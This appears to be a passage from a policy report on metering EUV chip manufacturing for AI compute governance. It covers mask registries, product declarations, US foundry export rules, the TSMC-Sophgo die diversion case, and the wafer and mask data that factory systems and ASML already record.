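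A verifier could instead record the accidental defects in each blank's reflective coating. Every blank has a few, and the supplier maps them before the mask shop receives it. If enough of them remained detectable after patterning, inspectors could use the map to confirm that a mask was on its registered blank. A mask shop would find it very difficult to reproduce the same defects on another blank. The defects would identify the mask but not the wafers it had printed, since mask shops try to position the pattern so that the defects do not print.

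### Duplicates, revisions and shared masks

Chipmakers keep duplicate masks so that production can continue while a mask is cleaned, and they may need more to run several scanners at once. Duplicates have the same pattern and layout hash, but each needs its own registry entry. Otherwise a chipmaker could register one mask, make two and use the second for wafers it did not report. The registry should also not treat a duplicate as evidence of a new design.

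Revisions are more complicated because they often replace only part of a mask set. If a designer fixes a wiring error, the foundry may make two new masks and reuse the others, which then belong to both versions of the chip. A company could also make two products with the same lower layers but different wiring. The number of wafers exposed through a shared mask would not show how many became each product, so the verifier would have to follow each lot to the layers where the designs differ.

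One mask may also carry several designs. The field of a standard EUV scanner measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. A mask might use 500 square millimetres of this field for an accelerator and 250 for a networking chip, with the rest left for test structures and the gaps between chips. The registry would record these areas, and the verifier could use them to divide each pass between the products.

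For test wafers, foundries let customers share the cost of a mask set by putting many small designs on it, then print a few wafers for all of them. Declaring every design in full would take a lot of work and cover very little EUV capacity. The foundry could instead register these masks as test masks, with a list of the customers and their areas on the mask. But the registry would need to limit how many wafers they print, perhaps to 100 per mask set, after which the foundry would have to declare each design in full. Otherwise, a company could register a production mask as a test mask.

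The registry could accept a logged repair to a mask without requiring a new entry, because repairs affect such small areas that a mask shop couldn't realistically use them to turn a phone processor into an accelerator. Most repairs remove stray material or fill in a missing piece, which makes the mask match its file more closely. But if a defect in the reflective coating distorts the image, the mask shop may change the shape of the absorber around it to compensate. Inspectors comparing the mask with its file would then find a real difference, and would need the repair log to tell whether it was legitimate.

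### Mask-work registration in the United States

The United States has registered chip layouts since the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. The Act protects the "mask work", the series of images that defines the pattern of a chip's layers. The owner gets ten years of protection against copying, but loses it if they don't apply to register the mask work with the US Copyright Office within two years of the chip's first commercial use anywhere in the world.

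Applicants whose chips are already on the market must deposit samples, along with drawings, plots or photographs of the chip's layers magnified at least 20 times. The rule dates from a time when chips had much larger features, and a line 20 nanometres wide is still too small to see at 20 times magnification.

Applicants may withhold some of this material as trade secrets. If a chip is already on the market and has five or more layers, they may withhold up to two layers in every five. In place of each withheld layer, they submit either its design data printed on microfilm or a similar medium, or an image with the sensitive parts blocked out. More of the image must be visible than hidden. If the chip is not yet on the market, they may withhold any layer on broadly similar terms.

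Companies have rarely sued under the Act. In the best-known case, a US appeals court in 1992 upheld a verdict that AMD had copied layouts belonging to Brooktree, a smaller chip company. Few designers register their layouts today, partly because modern chips are usually too complex to copy from photographs.

The Act shows that a government office can register chip layouts while letting companies keep parts of them secret. But registration is voluntary and may come two years after sales begin, whereas a meter would need the entry before the first wafer. The Copyright Office registers the design and not the physical masks, so its records cannot show how many copies of a mask exist. A company seeking protection has a good reason to describe its work accurately to the Copyright Office, but with a meter it might gain more from a false entry.

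### Source codes on optical discs

Governments have more experience tracing CDs and DVDs to the equipment that made them. A factory presses these discs from a master, much as a chip factory prints wafers from a mask. In 1994, the recording industry's international federation, IFPI, and the electronics company Philips introduced source identification codes to fight piracy. One code on each disc identifies the laser recorder that made the master, and another identifies the mould that pressed the disc.

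The codes began as a voluntary scheme, but several governments made them part of a licensing system. A 1998 Hong Kong law requires disc manufacturers to obtain a licence from the customs authority and mark their discs with a code, and lets officers inspect their factories. Malaysia, Taiwan and Singapore passed similar laws between 2000 and 2004.

Some pirate factories left out the codes or scratched them off the moulds. IFPI responded by collecting sample discs from known factories so that it could identify where an uncoded disc was made by comparing the microscopic marks that each mould leaves. It is difficult to say how much the codes and licences reduced piracy. Pirates could move their production lines to other countries, and many later switched to recordable discs and then to the internet.

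Chipmakers would have fewer ways to avoid a similar system, because nobody can print EUV layers with a home computer or buy scanners from a second manufacturer. Governments could also add a version of the disc codes to the mask registry by licensing multi-beam mask writers and requiring each machine to put its own code on every mask it writes. Inspectors would know something was wrong if a mask had no valid code, and they could use the code on a suspicious mask to find out which machine's log to examine.

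## Declaring what product a mask belongs to

Each mask set in the registry needs a declared product type that the verifier can check. A short list of types would make this easier, for example AI accelerators, phone processors, PC and server processors, networking chips, HBM, other memory and everything else.

The closest existing system is a US export rule from January 2025, which requires foundries to treat nearly all advanced processors as AI chips unless a company that the US government trusts vouches for them.

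### Who knows what a chip is for

The designer knows the most about the product, since it chose the circuits, wrote the specifications and usually deals with the buyers. If an agreement limited AI chips, the designer would also have the most to gain from a false declaration.

The foundry knows the manufacturing process, the die size and the number of wafers. It also holds the layout file, but its contract with the customer may prohibit it from analysing the file. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, wrote the January 2025 rule partly for this reason (BIS, 2025). BIS also explains that performance is hard to judge from a design file. The layout fixes how many arithmetic circuits a chip has, but the chip's speed also depends on how fast those circuits run and whether the customer switches some of them off.

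The packaging company cuts up the wafer and mounts the dies, so it can see how many go into each product and whether HBM sits beside them. Many designers use an independent packager, known as an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US industry's trade body, told BIS that only the company doing the packaging, not one that just tests chips, can check a product's transistor count (SIA, 2025).

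Packaging comes too late for a registry, however, which needs a declaration before the first wafer. The designer could declare the product type when the mask shop registers the masks, and the foundry could confirm the process and die size. The packager would later report what products the dies became. If that report contradicted the declaration, the verifier could correct the totals back to the first wafer.

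Memory makers often do all three jobs themselves, so a verifier would have to get information from their buyers. It could ask accelerator companies how much HBM they bought and compare their answers with what the memory makers declared.

### Properties that could test a declaration

The most direct test for an AI chip is how much arithmetic it can do. US export controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

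TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation.

Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. A phone processor that performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 280. Since October 2023, the strictest US category has covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in large numbers.

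A verifier can measure TPP only on a finished chip, and until then must rely on the designer's figures. Other properties are available earlier but do not distinguish the product types as well.

| Property | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Process node (generation of manufacturing technology) | Foundry | Phone processors and accelerators share nodes |
| Die size | Foundry, from the mask | Some accelerators consist of several small dies |
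| Transistor count | Foundry for one die, packager for the whole product | Some laptop processors have more than some accelerators |
| HBM interface | Foundry from the layout, packager from the product | Some accelerators use other memory |
| Processing performance | Designer, or a laboratory with a finished chip | Comes late, and the designer can switch circuits off |

Die size distinguishes a typical phone processor, at around 100 square millimetres, from a large accelerator such as Nvidia's H100, at 814. It works less well for an accelerator like AMD's MI300X, which spreads its main computing circuits over eight chiplets (separate dies combined in one package) of about 115 square millimetres each.

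Counting the transistors on all the dies in a package solves that problem. But a test based on transistor count alone would rate Apple's M3 Max laptop processor, which has 92 billion transistors, as more likely to be an accelerator than the H100, which has 80 billion.

The memory interface distinguishes these two chips, since the H100 uses HBM and the M3 Max does not. Each stack of HBM needs at least 1,024 data connections, which take up a large, regular area near the edge of the processor die. An expert could find this area in the layout, and the designer could not easily disguise it because it has to fit a standard memory stack. But some accelerators do not use HBM. Nvidia's L40S data-centre accelerator uses graphics memory, and Cerebras builds its accelerators with memory on the processor itself. Some server processors and networking chips do use HBM.

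A registry could combine the tests. It might accept a declaration that a mask is for a phone chip after a brief check if the die is small and has no HBM interface. For any die that is large or has an HBM interface, it might ask for performance figures and a finished sample, which would show whether the early declaration was true. Small dies designed to be joined to others would also need a closer look.

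For memory, the most useful property may be the number of through-silicon vias, which are vertical connections through the die. HBM dies have thousands of them to carry signals up and down the stack, while ordinary DRAM usually has none. BIS already uses "more than 3000 through-silicon vias per die" as one criterion for advanced DRAM. Factories do not need EUV to make the vias, but they have to keep circuits out of the space around each one, so the gaps should be visible on the EUV masks.

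### The US foundry due diligence rule

BIS first tried to help foundries recognise AI chips in October 2023, when it told them to treat any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a "red flag", or warning sign. A red flag does not ban a sale, but the foundry has to ask who will use the chip and for what. If the answers do not settle the matter, it should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

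The warning sign had two serious gaps. BIS concluded that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance thresholds, and foundries had no guidance for those. A customer could also order a die just below the limit, then pay a packager to put it into a more powerful product. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, foundries had found it very difficult to detect when customers misrepresented a chip's performance.

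The January 2025 rule starts from the opposite assumption. When a foundry or packager wants to export an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is in the strictest category and meant for data centres. "Advanced" here means that the foundry used a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon. This covers every logic chip that today's foundries print with EUV. The foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

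- The designer is on a list of companies that BIS has approved, or qualifies as "authorised" because of where it is based and the information it agrees to supply.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the transistor count is below the limit.
- A packager approved by BIS packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

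The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. For products without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS considers a product below these limits very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip.

Nobody has to count the transistors. BIS defines an approximate count for each die as

transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × die area,

where the density is what the manufacturing process can achieve. At 140 million per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, a single die reaches the limit of 30 billion at 214 square millimetres. The foundry can work this out from the process and the size of the die without opening the design file. A verifier could do the same with the areas in the mask registry.

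The formula also addresses SIA's objection to counting "dummy" transistors, which designers put in empty parts of a chip only to help the factory polish and etch the wafer evenly. SIA asked BIS to exclude them. Taken literally, the formula counts the transistors that would fit on the die, whether or not they work, so the number of dummies doesn't affect the result. This can overstate a chip's real transistor count considerably, but it prevents arguments about which transistors to include.

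A fixed limit will catch more ordinary chips as transistors shrink. At 300 million transistors per square millimetre, a phone processor of 100 square millimetres would reach 30 billion transistors. The rising limits allow for some of this growth. The largest phone chip designers are also on the approved list, so the limits don't affect them.

### Approved companies and quarterly reports

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, and 24 packagers. Other designers could be authorised if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries that cooperate with US export controls, and neither they nor their ultimate parent company was based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

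The foundry has to send BIS a quarterly report on each authorised designer. The report lists the designer's name and address, the names and model numbers of any chips in the strictest category, including those BIS presumes to be in it, and how many of each the foundry sold to the designer. It is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter.

The foundry also completes a form about the designer. The form's questions include whether the designer lacks a website, has an invalid address or shares senior managers with a company on a US screening list. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag.

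These reports contain some of what a meter would need, but they leave out the approved designers, which design most of the world's AI chips. That suits export control, because BIS mainly wants to know whether a designer might pass chips to a prohibited buyer. But a meter has to count Nvidia's accelerators even if BIS trusts Nvidia. The reports also give numbers of chips rather than wafers or EUV passes, and they do not identify the masks.

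SIA objected that, under the rule, a foundry may need the packager's attestation before it ships the wafers, when the packager has only a plan for the finished product. SIA also asked BIS to exempt a foundry's own test chips and chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. The transistor exemption would be risky for a meter, because a company could build an accelerator from many small chiplets. SIA partly acknowledged this risk by suggesting that BIS could withhold the exemption from chips with HBM or an equivalent, such as connections to other dies.

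SIA also asked BIS to exempt shared test wafers completely or, failing that, to exempt up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer on each shared run. This proposal suggests that 10 wafers would be enough for most customers, so a mask registry could use it to set its own limit for test masks.

### Changes to the rule in 2026

The foundry rule is still in force, though BIS has changed it twice. It took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. BIS issued it in the same week as the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader system of worldwide licences for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, but the foundry rule remained in effect, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in 2026.

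Under the original text, designers had authorised status until 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer would keep it only if it applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. Less than a week before the deadline, BIS moved it to 31 December 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) says companies needed more time to apply and BIS needed more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to result in 20 more approved designers.

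A larger change took effect on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement. An AI chip now needs a licence only for certain destinations, companies and uses. The presumption about advanced logic chips remains, but some designers have fewer ways to overcome it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

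*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that foundries and packagers can no longer vouch for a chip if its designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is based in China, Russia or another country that BIS considers a concern. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A designer in these countries can overcome the presumption only through its own approved or authorised status. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips as separate dies, each below the transistor limit.

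The change mostly affects smaller designers, because they relied on these attestations when they lacked their own approval. The Malaysian designer SkyeChip is working out the consequences with its foundry and packaging partners but expects no material effect on its revenue this financial year, according to Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions*.

The amendment is a reason to be cautious about relying on transistor limits in a mask registry. BIS now considers these limits too easy to evade when it doesn't trust the designer, even if an approved packager has checked the finished product.

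### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

BIS wrote the January 2025 rule shortly after learning that customer declarations could fail badly. TSMC had stopped supplying the Chinese technology company Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions. In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerator.

TechInsights told TSMC, which notified the US government. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain. Sophgo was therefore TSMC's customer on paper, and nothing in the order named Huawei. Little has been published about what Sophgo told TSMC the chip was for. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

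Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that, according to government sources, TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies. That would be enough for a million units of Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, which uses two dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that the total was nearly 3 million. He argued that TSMC should not have made the chip for any company based in China, because the chip's design showed that it was for AI.

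TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt shipments of certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 the department added Sophgo to its list of companies that need a licence to receive US technology. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. TSMC has said that a foundry's position in the supply chain limits what it can know about how its chips are finally used.

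Published estimates put the die at about 665 square millimetres, which helps explain why the old warning sign was weak. At the transistor density of Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes on a 7-nanometre process, the die would have about 44 billion transistors, fewer than the 50 billion needed to trigger the warning sign. The formula in the 2025 rule, with a maximum density of about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, gives about 60 billion. Both figures are well above the new limit of 30 billion, and Sophgo could not have qualified as an authorised designer because it is Chinese. On these estimates, the new rule would have blocked the order even if TSMC knew nothing about the chip's purpose.

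### What a mask registry would have caught

TSMC's first 7-nanometre process used only DUV lithography, and the company added EUV in later versions. If the dies came from the first version, a registry would have included their masks only if it covered DUV as well as EUV.

If the registry had covered them and Sophgo had declared the die as something other than an accelerator, the die's size and HBM interface should have prompted a closer inspection. But Sophgo might have truthfully declared it as an AI chip, since the company sold AI chips under its own name. The meter would then have given the correct total for AI, and only the customer would have been recorded falsely.

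Hashes of the layout files would not have revealed Huawei either, unless Huawei had registered exactly the same file.

The number of dies would have been more suspicious. About 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so 2 to 3 million would take 25,000 to 37,500 wafers, or more if some dies were defective. A verifier could have asked Sophgo which products used so many dies and who had bought those products. A designer with a small share of the AI market would have struggled to answer without inventing customers.

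The registry would also have helped after TechInsights found the die. Investigators could have matched it to a mask set, then looked up when TSMC used the masks and how many wafers it printed with them. This would have given them a much better figure than an estimate of 2 to 3 million dies. They would still have needed shipping and packaging records to trace where the dies went after leaving TSMC.

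### Dies with more than one use

Even an honest designer can't always name a single product type for a mask. Nvidia sold the same die, the AD102, in the GeForce RTX 4090 gaming card and in the L40S data-centre accelerator. Both use the same masks, and Nvidia can decide which to make after the wafer is finished.

The performance of the final product does not settle which product a mask belongs to. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, which put it above the US threshold of 4,800 even though Nvidia sold it for games. Nvidia then made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, by switching off some of the circuits on the same die. A mask registry would list one design for both chips, although only the RTX 4090 is export-controlled.

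Chiplets cause a different problem, because a die may do only part of the work in each product that uses it. AMD used its Zen 4 processor chiplet in desktop and server processors and in the MI300A, which combines three of these chiplets with accelerator dies and HBM. Some Zen 4 chiplet wafers were therefore used for an AI accelerator, although the chiplet itself is not one.

Memory makers decide the use of many dies even later, after they have tested the finished DRAM and sorted it by speed and quality for different markets. Phones and AI servers with Nvidia's Grace processor use the same kind of low-power DRAM. HBM is easier to classify because its vias and wide interface make it unsuitable as ordinary memory. A defective HBM die cannot be sold as laptop memory, so the verifier can safely count the EUV passes used to make it towards HBM.

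### Choosing a rule for mixed uses

A verifier could classify these dies by their main use, by the most capable product they could go into, or by sales records. The choice can change the result completely. Suppose a foundry prints 10,000 wafers of a graphics die, and the designer sells 60% of the dies in gaming cards and 40% in AI accelerators.

| Rule | Wafers counted as AI | Main advantage | Main problem |
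|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | 0 | Needs only one declaration | Hides a large minority use |
| Highest capability | 10,000 | Hard to evade, and works before the first wafer | Overstates AI use |
| Sales records | 4,000 | Closest to actual use | Arrives late and depends on honest sellers |

A rule that classifies each design by its main use would be easy to exploit. A company could keep AI sales at 49% of each design's output and report no AI production. The rule is reasonable only where the secondary use is too small to matter.

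Highest capability is the safest rule for enforcing a limit, because the designer cannot reduce the count by relabelling the product. But it would be unfair to companies that mostly sell gaming cards, and might push them to design separate gaming dies with fewer AI circuits. It would also give absurd results for chiplets and ordinary memory. If using a Zen 4 chiplet in one accelerator made the chiplet's whole design an AI product, the meter would count millions of desktop processors as AI.

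Sales records avoid these distortions, but they show the use the seller intended, which may differ from what the buyer did with the product. In 2023, workshops in China were reportedly removing the processors from RTX 4090 gaming cards and rebuilding them as cards for AI servers. A false buyer can also make the records wrong, as the Sophgo case shows. Chipmakers would also be reluctant to reveal how much of each product each customer buys.

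US export controls already combine two of these approaches. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the strictest category no matter how the company markets it. Below that, the controls apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres, which spares less powerful gaming cards.

A meter could use a similar combination. For a die that can run large AI workloads by itself, the verifier would provisionally count all the wafers as AI, then move some to other types when the company supplied credible sales records. Dies with no records would stay in the AI total, which would give the company a reason to report promptly. For chiplets that only support an accelerator, the verifier would use packaging records from the start.

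Ordinary DRAM could remain in its own category. Following every memory chip into a phone or server would require far more sales data than tracking accelerators, and a limit on AI chips could rely on the processor and HBM instead. If needed, governments could later estimate how much ordinary memory went into AI servers using information from the companies that build them.

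## What scanners and factory systems already record

To count the wafers printed with each registered mask, a verifier could start with data that factories already collect. A scanner that runs the wrong mask or recipe can ruin an entire lot of wafers within ten minutes, so factory software checks and logs every step. But the software is designed to prevent mistakes and keep the machines busy, and it leaves out some of the data a meter would need.

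### One lot at one EUV layer

The steps below show how a highly automated factory typically handles a lot of 24 wafers that is ready for the first exposure of its second metal layer. Chipmakers differ in the details.

The MES holds a route for each product, which lists every step in order. When a lot's next step is an EUV exposure, the MES picks a scanner that engineers have approved for that step and sends the wafers there through the factory's transport system. The resulting record includes the lot, its internal product code, the step, the scanner and the time.

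The mask travels from storage to the scanner in a protective pod. The scanner reads the mask's identifier and sends it to the factory's software, which stops the job if the lot needs a different mask. A recently used mask may already be in the scanner's internal library.

Wafers arrive in a sealed carrier at a machine called a track, which is connected to the scanner. The track coats wafers with resist before exposure and bakes and develops them afterwards. It reads the carrier's identifier and checks which slots contain wafers. The factory's software sends a job that lists the wafers to process and the recipe to use. For the scanner, the recipe sets the dose, the focus and the arrangement of fields on the wafer.

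The scanner measures the position of each wafer, exposes it field by field, and logs the times, the dose and any errors. After development, another machine measures a few of the wafers to check that the lines have the right width and sit correctly over the layer below. If they do not, the factory washes off the resist and repeats the exposure, which is called rework. Otherwise the MES marks the step as complete and sends the lot to etching.

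These steps produce enough data for a record like the one below. The layout is a suggestion, the values are invented, and the mask is the one from the sample registry entry.

| Field | Example | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Lot | L48817 | MES |
| Wafer | 7 of 24 | MES and track |
| Lot type | Production | MES |
| Product code | K7-114 | MES |
| Layer | Metal 2, exposure 1 of 2 | MES |
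| Scanner | EUV-06, an NXE:3800E | MES and scanner |
| Mask | 0048213 | Scanner |
| Recipe | K7-114-M2A, version 12 | MES and scanner |
| Dose | 45 mJ/cm² | Scanner |
| Fields | 84 | Scanner |
| Exposure start | 02:14:08 | Scanner |
| Exposure end | 02:14:30 | Scanner |
| Rework | No | MES |

This record would add one EUV pass and 22 seconds of scanner time to the totals for mask 0048213. The exposure takes longer than the scanner's rated 16 seconds because this layer needs a high dose.

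The times cover only the exposure, because ASML's scanners have two wafer stages and measure one wafer while exposing another. A verifier that added up each wafer's full time in the scanner would count some of the scanner's time twice.

Rework can leave a factory with more passes than its output seems to require. If the factory reworks wafer 7, the wafer takes two passes but gains only one layer. A meter should count both passes. Without the rework field, a verifier comparing passes with finished chips might suspect that the factory had hidden a wafer.

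The scanner model matters because a factory can print the same layer on different machines. Intel has approved certain layers of its 18A process for both standard and high-NA scanners at its Oregon factory, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). A high-NA scanner prints a field half the usual size, so it needs different masks and prints about twice as many fields per wafer. Designers can arrange their chips to fit the smaller field or use "stitching", which joins two exposures into one larger pattern, as ASML (2026) and Intel explained in September. A stitched layer could need two passes on a high-NA scanner but only one on a standard scanner.

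The full record may be split between systems. The MES records the product code and the scanner records the dose, so the factory would have to match their data by lot, wafer and time. The amount of data is small. Even at a generous 1,000 bytes per record, the 1.9 million passes that an NXE:3800E could complete in a year would take up less than 2 gigabytes.

### The standards that carry the data

Machines from different manufacturers can report to the same factory software because they follow standards published by SEMI. SEMI's list of automation standards includes most of the standards an exposure record would rely on.

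| Standard | What it covers | What it adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| E5 (SECS-II) | Content of messages between machines and factory software | A common message structure |
| E37 (HSMS) | Sending those messages over a network | Delivery of the data |
| E30 (GEM) | Basic machine behaviour, such as reporting events and alarms | A report when something happens |
| E87 | Wafer carriers | Which carrier arrived |
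| E90 | Individual wafers inside a machine | Which wafers the machine processed |
| E40 and E94 | Process jobs and control jobs | Which recipe the machine ran on which wafers |
| E109 | Masks and their pods | Which mask was in the scanner |
| E116 | Machine performance | How long the scanner was busy |

A process job applies a recipe to a set of wafers, and a control job puts one or more process jobs in order. Carrier reports can be detailed enough to show when a machine clamps a carrier and when it opens the carrier's door, according to PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E87 Standard*.

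Kontron AIS's *SEMI E90* explains that once wafers are inside a machine, the machine reports where each one is as it moves, and the factory's wafer-tracking software can work out from this whether the machine has processed it. A proposal submitted to SEMI describes E90 as widely adopted in factories that use 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for all EUV production. It also argues that factories need finer detail as machines with several processing stations become more complex. With a linked track and scanner, for example, a verifier cannot tell when the exposure took place from a report that shows only that a wafer has been through the whole system.

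E109 is the most important of these standards for a meter. Kontron AIS's *SEMI E109* describes it as carrier and wafer tracking combined, but for masks. SEMI first published the standard in 2001 and reapproved the current version in 2023. It covers lithography machines, mask inspection machines and mask storage. Its functions include verifying each mask's identifier and tracking how much the factory uses the mask.

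*Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard*, by PDF Solutions, lists a report that a machine sends when it allocates a mask to a lot (a batch of wafers). PDF Solutions, which sells software for such standards, also says that 300-millimetre factories require E109 on machines that handle masks. If so, every EUV scanner in production should be able to report which mask it used for which lot.

"Usage" could mean wafers, fields, jobs or hours, so a verifier would have to require one unit. A mask that prints 84 fields on each of 24 wafers has a usage of 2,016 counted by field, but only 24 counted by wafer.

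Under the E116 standard for performance tracking, a scanner reports whether it is idle, busy or blocked by an error, according to Kontron AIS's *SEMI E116*. These reports give the total busy time for the whole machine, which a verifier could compare with the combined exposure time for all the masks the scanner used. The two would not match exactly, because a scanner also spends time changing masks and calibrating, but a large gap would need an explanation.

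PDF Solutions' *Front End Process Standards* lists two less prominent standards that would help with timing: E148, for synchronising clocks, and E168, for measuring how long products spend at different stages. Wafers leave the scanner only seconds apart, so if the scanner's clock is a minute ahead of the track's, matching by time alone would assign the dose to the wrong wafer.

All of these standards are meant to let machines and software interpret each other's messages. They do not make false messages hard to send. Protection against them falls under SEMI's separate cybersecurity standards.

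### Why factories count wafers for each mask

Factories have a reason to track the use of each mask. Masks collect dirt and are damaged by light and handling, and a defect on a mask can appear on every wafer printed with it, so factories must decide how long they can use a mask before inspecting or cleaning it.

Automatic counting of mask movements is at least two decades old. In a 2005 patent application, *Method for dynamically monitoring a reticle*, Haffner, Eggers and colleagues wrote that factories generally counted a mask's movements automatically and inspected it after a fixed number of movements or a fixed time. They considered this too crude because it ignores how much light the mask has received. They proposed calculating how many wafers the factory can safely expose before the next inspection.

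The calculation begins with the light that reaches the mask for each wafer:

energy per wafer = dose × fields per wafer ÷ (*M*² × *T*),

where *M* is how many times the lens shrinks the pattern and *T* is the fraction of light that gets through the lens. Shrinking the pattern concentrates the light, so each square centimetre of the mask receives less than each square centimetre of the wafer. Absorption in the lens has the opposite effect, since more light must leave the mask to deliver the same dose.

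In one of the patent's examples, a DUV scanner delivers a dose of 26 mJ/cm² to each of 100 fields. Its lens shrinks the pattern by a factor of four in each direction and transmits 10% of the light. The formula gives 26 × 100 ÷ (16 × 0.1), or about 1,600 mJ/cm² for each wafer. Correcting for the mask's materials and pattern lowers the estimate for the back of the mask to about 880 mJ/cm². Haffner and colleagues set a limit of 4,000 J/cm², so the factory should inspect the back before exposing 4,500 wafers with the mask. The front receives less light, so the factory can inspect it as late as 10,600 wafers.

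These wafer limits would not apply to EUV masks, which are reflective and age differently. But a factory that used the method would need the dose, the number of fields and the number of wafers for every mask, and metering requires the same quantities. A patent application does not prove that any factory adopted the method.

Another patent, *Requalification controller for durables*, describes a simpler system that counts either the jobs that use a mask or the times workers or robots load it into a lithography machine. When the count reaches a warning level, the factory starts preparing for an inspection but keeps using the mask. At a higher limit, the factory takes the mask out of service. The counter returns to zero once the mask passes inspection.

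A verifier could easily misread such a counter, because a reading of 300 jobs could be the mask's lifetime total or only the total since its tenth inspection. The verifier would therefore need the full history of resets. The job count is also a poor measure of wafer volume, because a job can process a full lot or a single test wafer.

The number of wafers exposed has remained important for EUV. Preil and Westphal (2019), in *Open issues in mask technology as EUV enters high volume manufacturing*, expected the timing of mask inspections to depend on how many wafers the factory had exposed with the mask, how often it had loaded and unloaded the mask, and how long the mask had been in storage. KLA sells machines for inspecting EUV masks after repeated use in production.

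Chipmakers and researchers also measure mask problems by the number of wafers. TSMC's *A Practitioner of Green Power* reports that a dry-cleaning programme cut the particles landing on EUV masks from hundreds per 10,000 wafers to fewer than ten. A conference abstract published by SPIE, the international optics society, describes EUV pellicles that lasted for 5,000 to 50,000 wafers. In *Mask Contamination*, Chen assumes that a mask is cleaned about every 20,000 wafers and lasts for ten cleanings, which would allow about 200,000 passes per mask. Actual lifetimes probably vary a great deal.

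Commercial software can keep these counts. camLine's *Reticle Management* advertises a system that tracks each mask's location, usage count, inspection intervals and cleaning schedule, and exchanges data with the MES.

Together, these sources make it very likely that every EUV manufacturer has a wafer count for each mask, or could easily produce one. The factory also has a reason to keep its internal count accurate, since an undercount would delay inspections and could let defects spread to thousands of wafers. It could still give a verifier a different number.

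### What reaches ASML

ASML is the outside company most likely to see data from many chipmakers' EUV scanners, because its engineers maintain the machines in customers' factories. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, specialists in particular parts of the scanner, such as the stages that carry the wafer and mask, step in when the first team cannot solve a problem. Local staff resolve about 95% of issues, and ASML's regional support network helps with the rest.

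Engineers would struggle to diagnose a scanner without some of its logs, so ASML's staff presumably see a good deal of data about how each machine is running. How much of this data leaves the factory is less certain, because ASML's service contracts are confidential and chipmakers could restrict what ASML's engineers copy or send elsewhere. ASML also has little need to know what the customer is making. The number of exposures helps predict when a part will wear out, but whether the product is an accelerator does not affect the wear.

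ASML does receive some totals from its customers or their scanners. Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), in *EUV Industrialization*, an ASML conference presentation, devoted a section to the performance of scanners already installed in factories. The company has also published wafer totals for high-NA machines:

| Published | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 300,000 wafers | All customers |
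| Annual report for 2025 | More than 400,000 wafers by the end of the year | All customers |
| September 2026 | More than 1 million wafers | Intel Foundry |

ASML (2025) gave the first total with its third-quarter results and the second in its annual report. The September 2026 total covers only Intel's foundry business. Amir (2026), in *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*, puts that total at about three-quarters of all wafers ever exposed on high-NA machines, which suggests about 1.3 million worldwide.

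On these figures, chipmakers exposed about twice as many high-NA wafers in the first eight months of 2026 as in all previous years. Intel began volume production with high-NA scanners in 2026, so a large increase is plausible. But the totals may also have been counted differently. ASML and Intel's figure includes wafers used for testing and approving early machines, for research and development, and for producing some Core Ultra Series 3 laptop processors. The earlier announcements gave no similar breakdown.

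An analysis on the semiconductor website SemiWiki shows how much these definitions matter. Published totals for EUV implied that scanners exposed only about 40 wafers an hour on average, far below their rated speed. The author considered whether the totals counted each wafer only once, regardless of how many EUV layers it had. A scanner exposing 120 wafers an hour for a product with 15 EUV layers would then seem to process only 8 an hour. That is well below 40, so this way of counting could not explain the gap by itself. The author suggested that the totals might fit if only 20% of the wafers were for production and the rest were for research and development.

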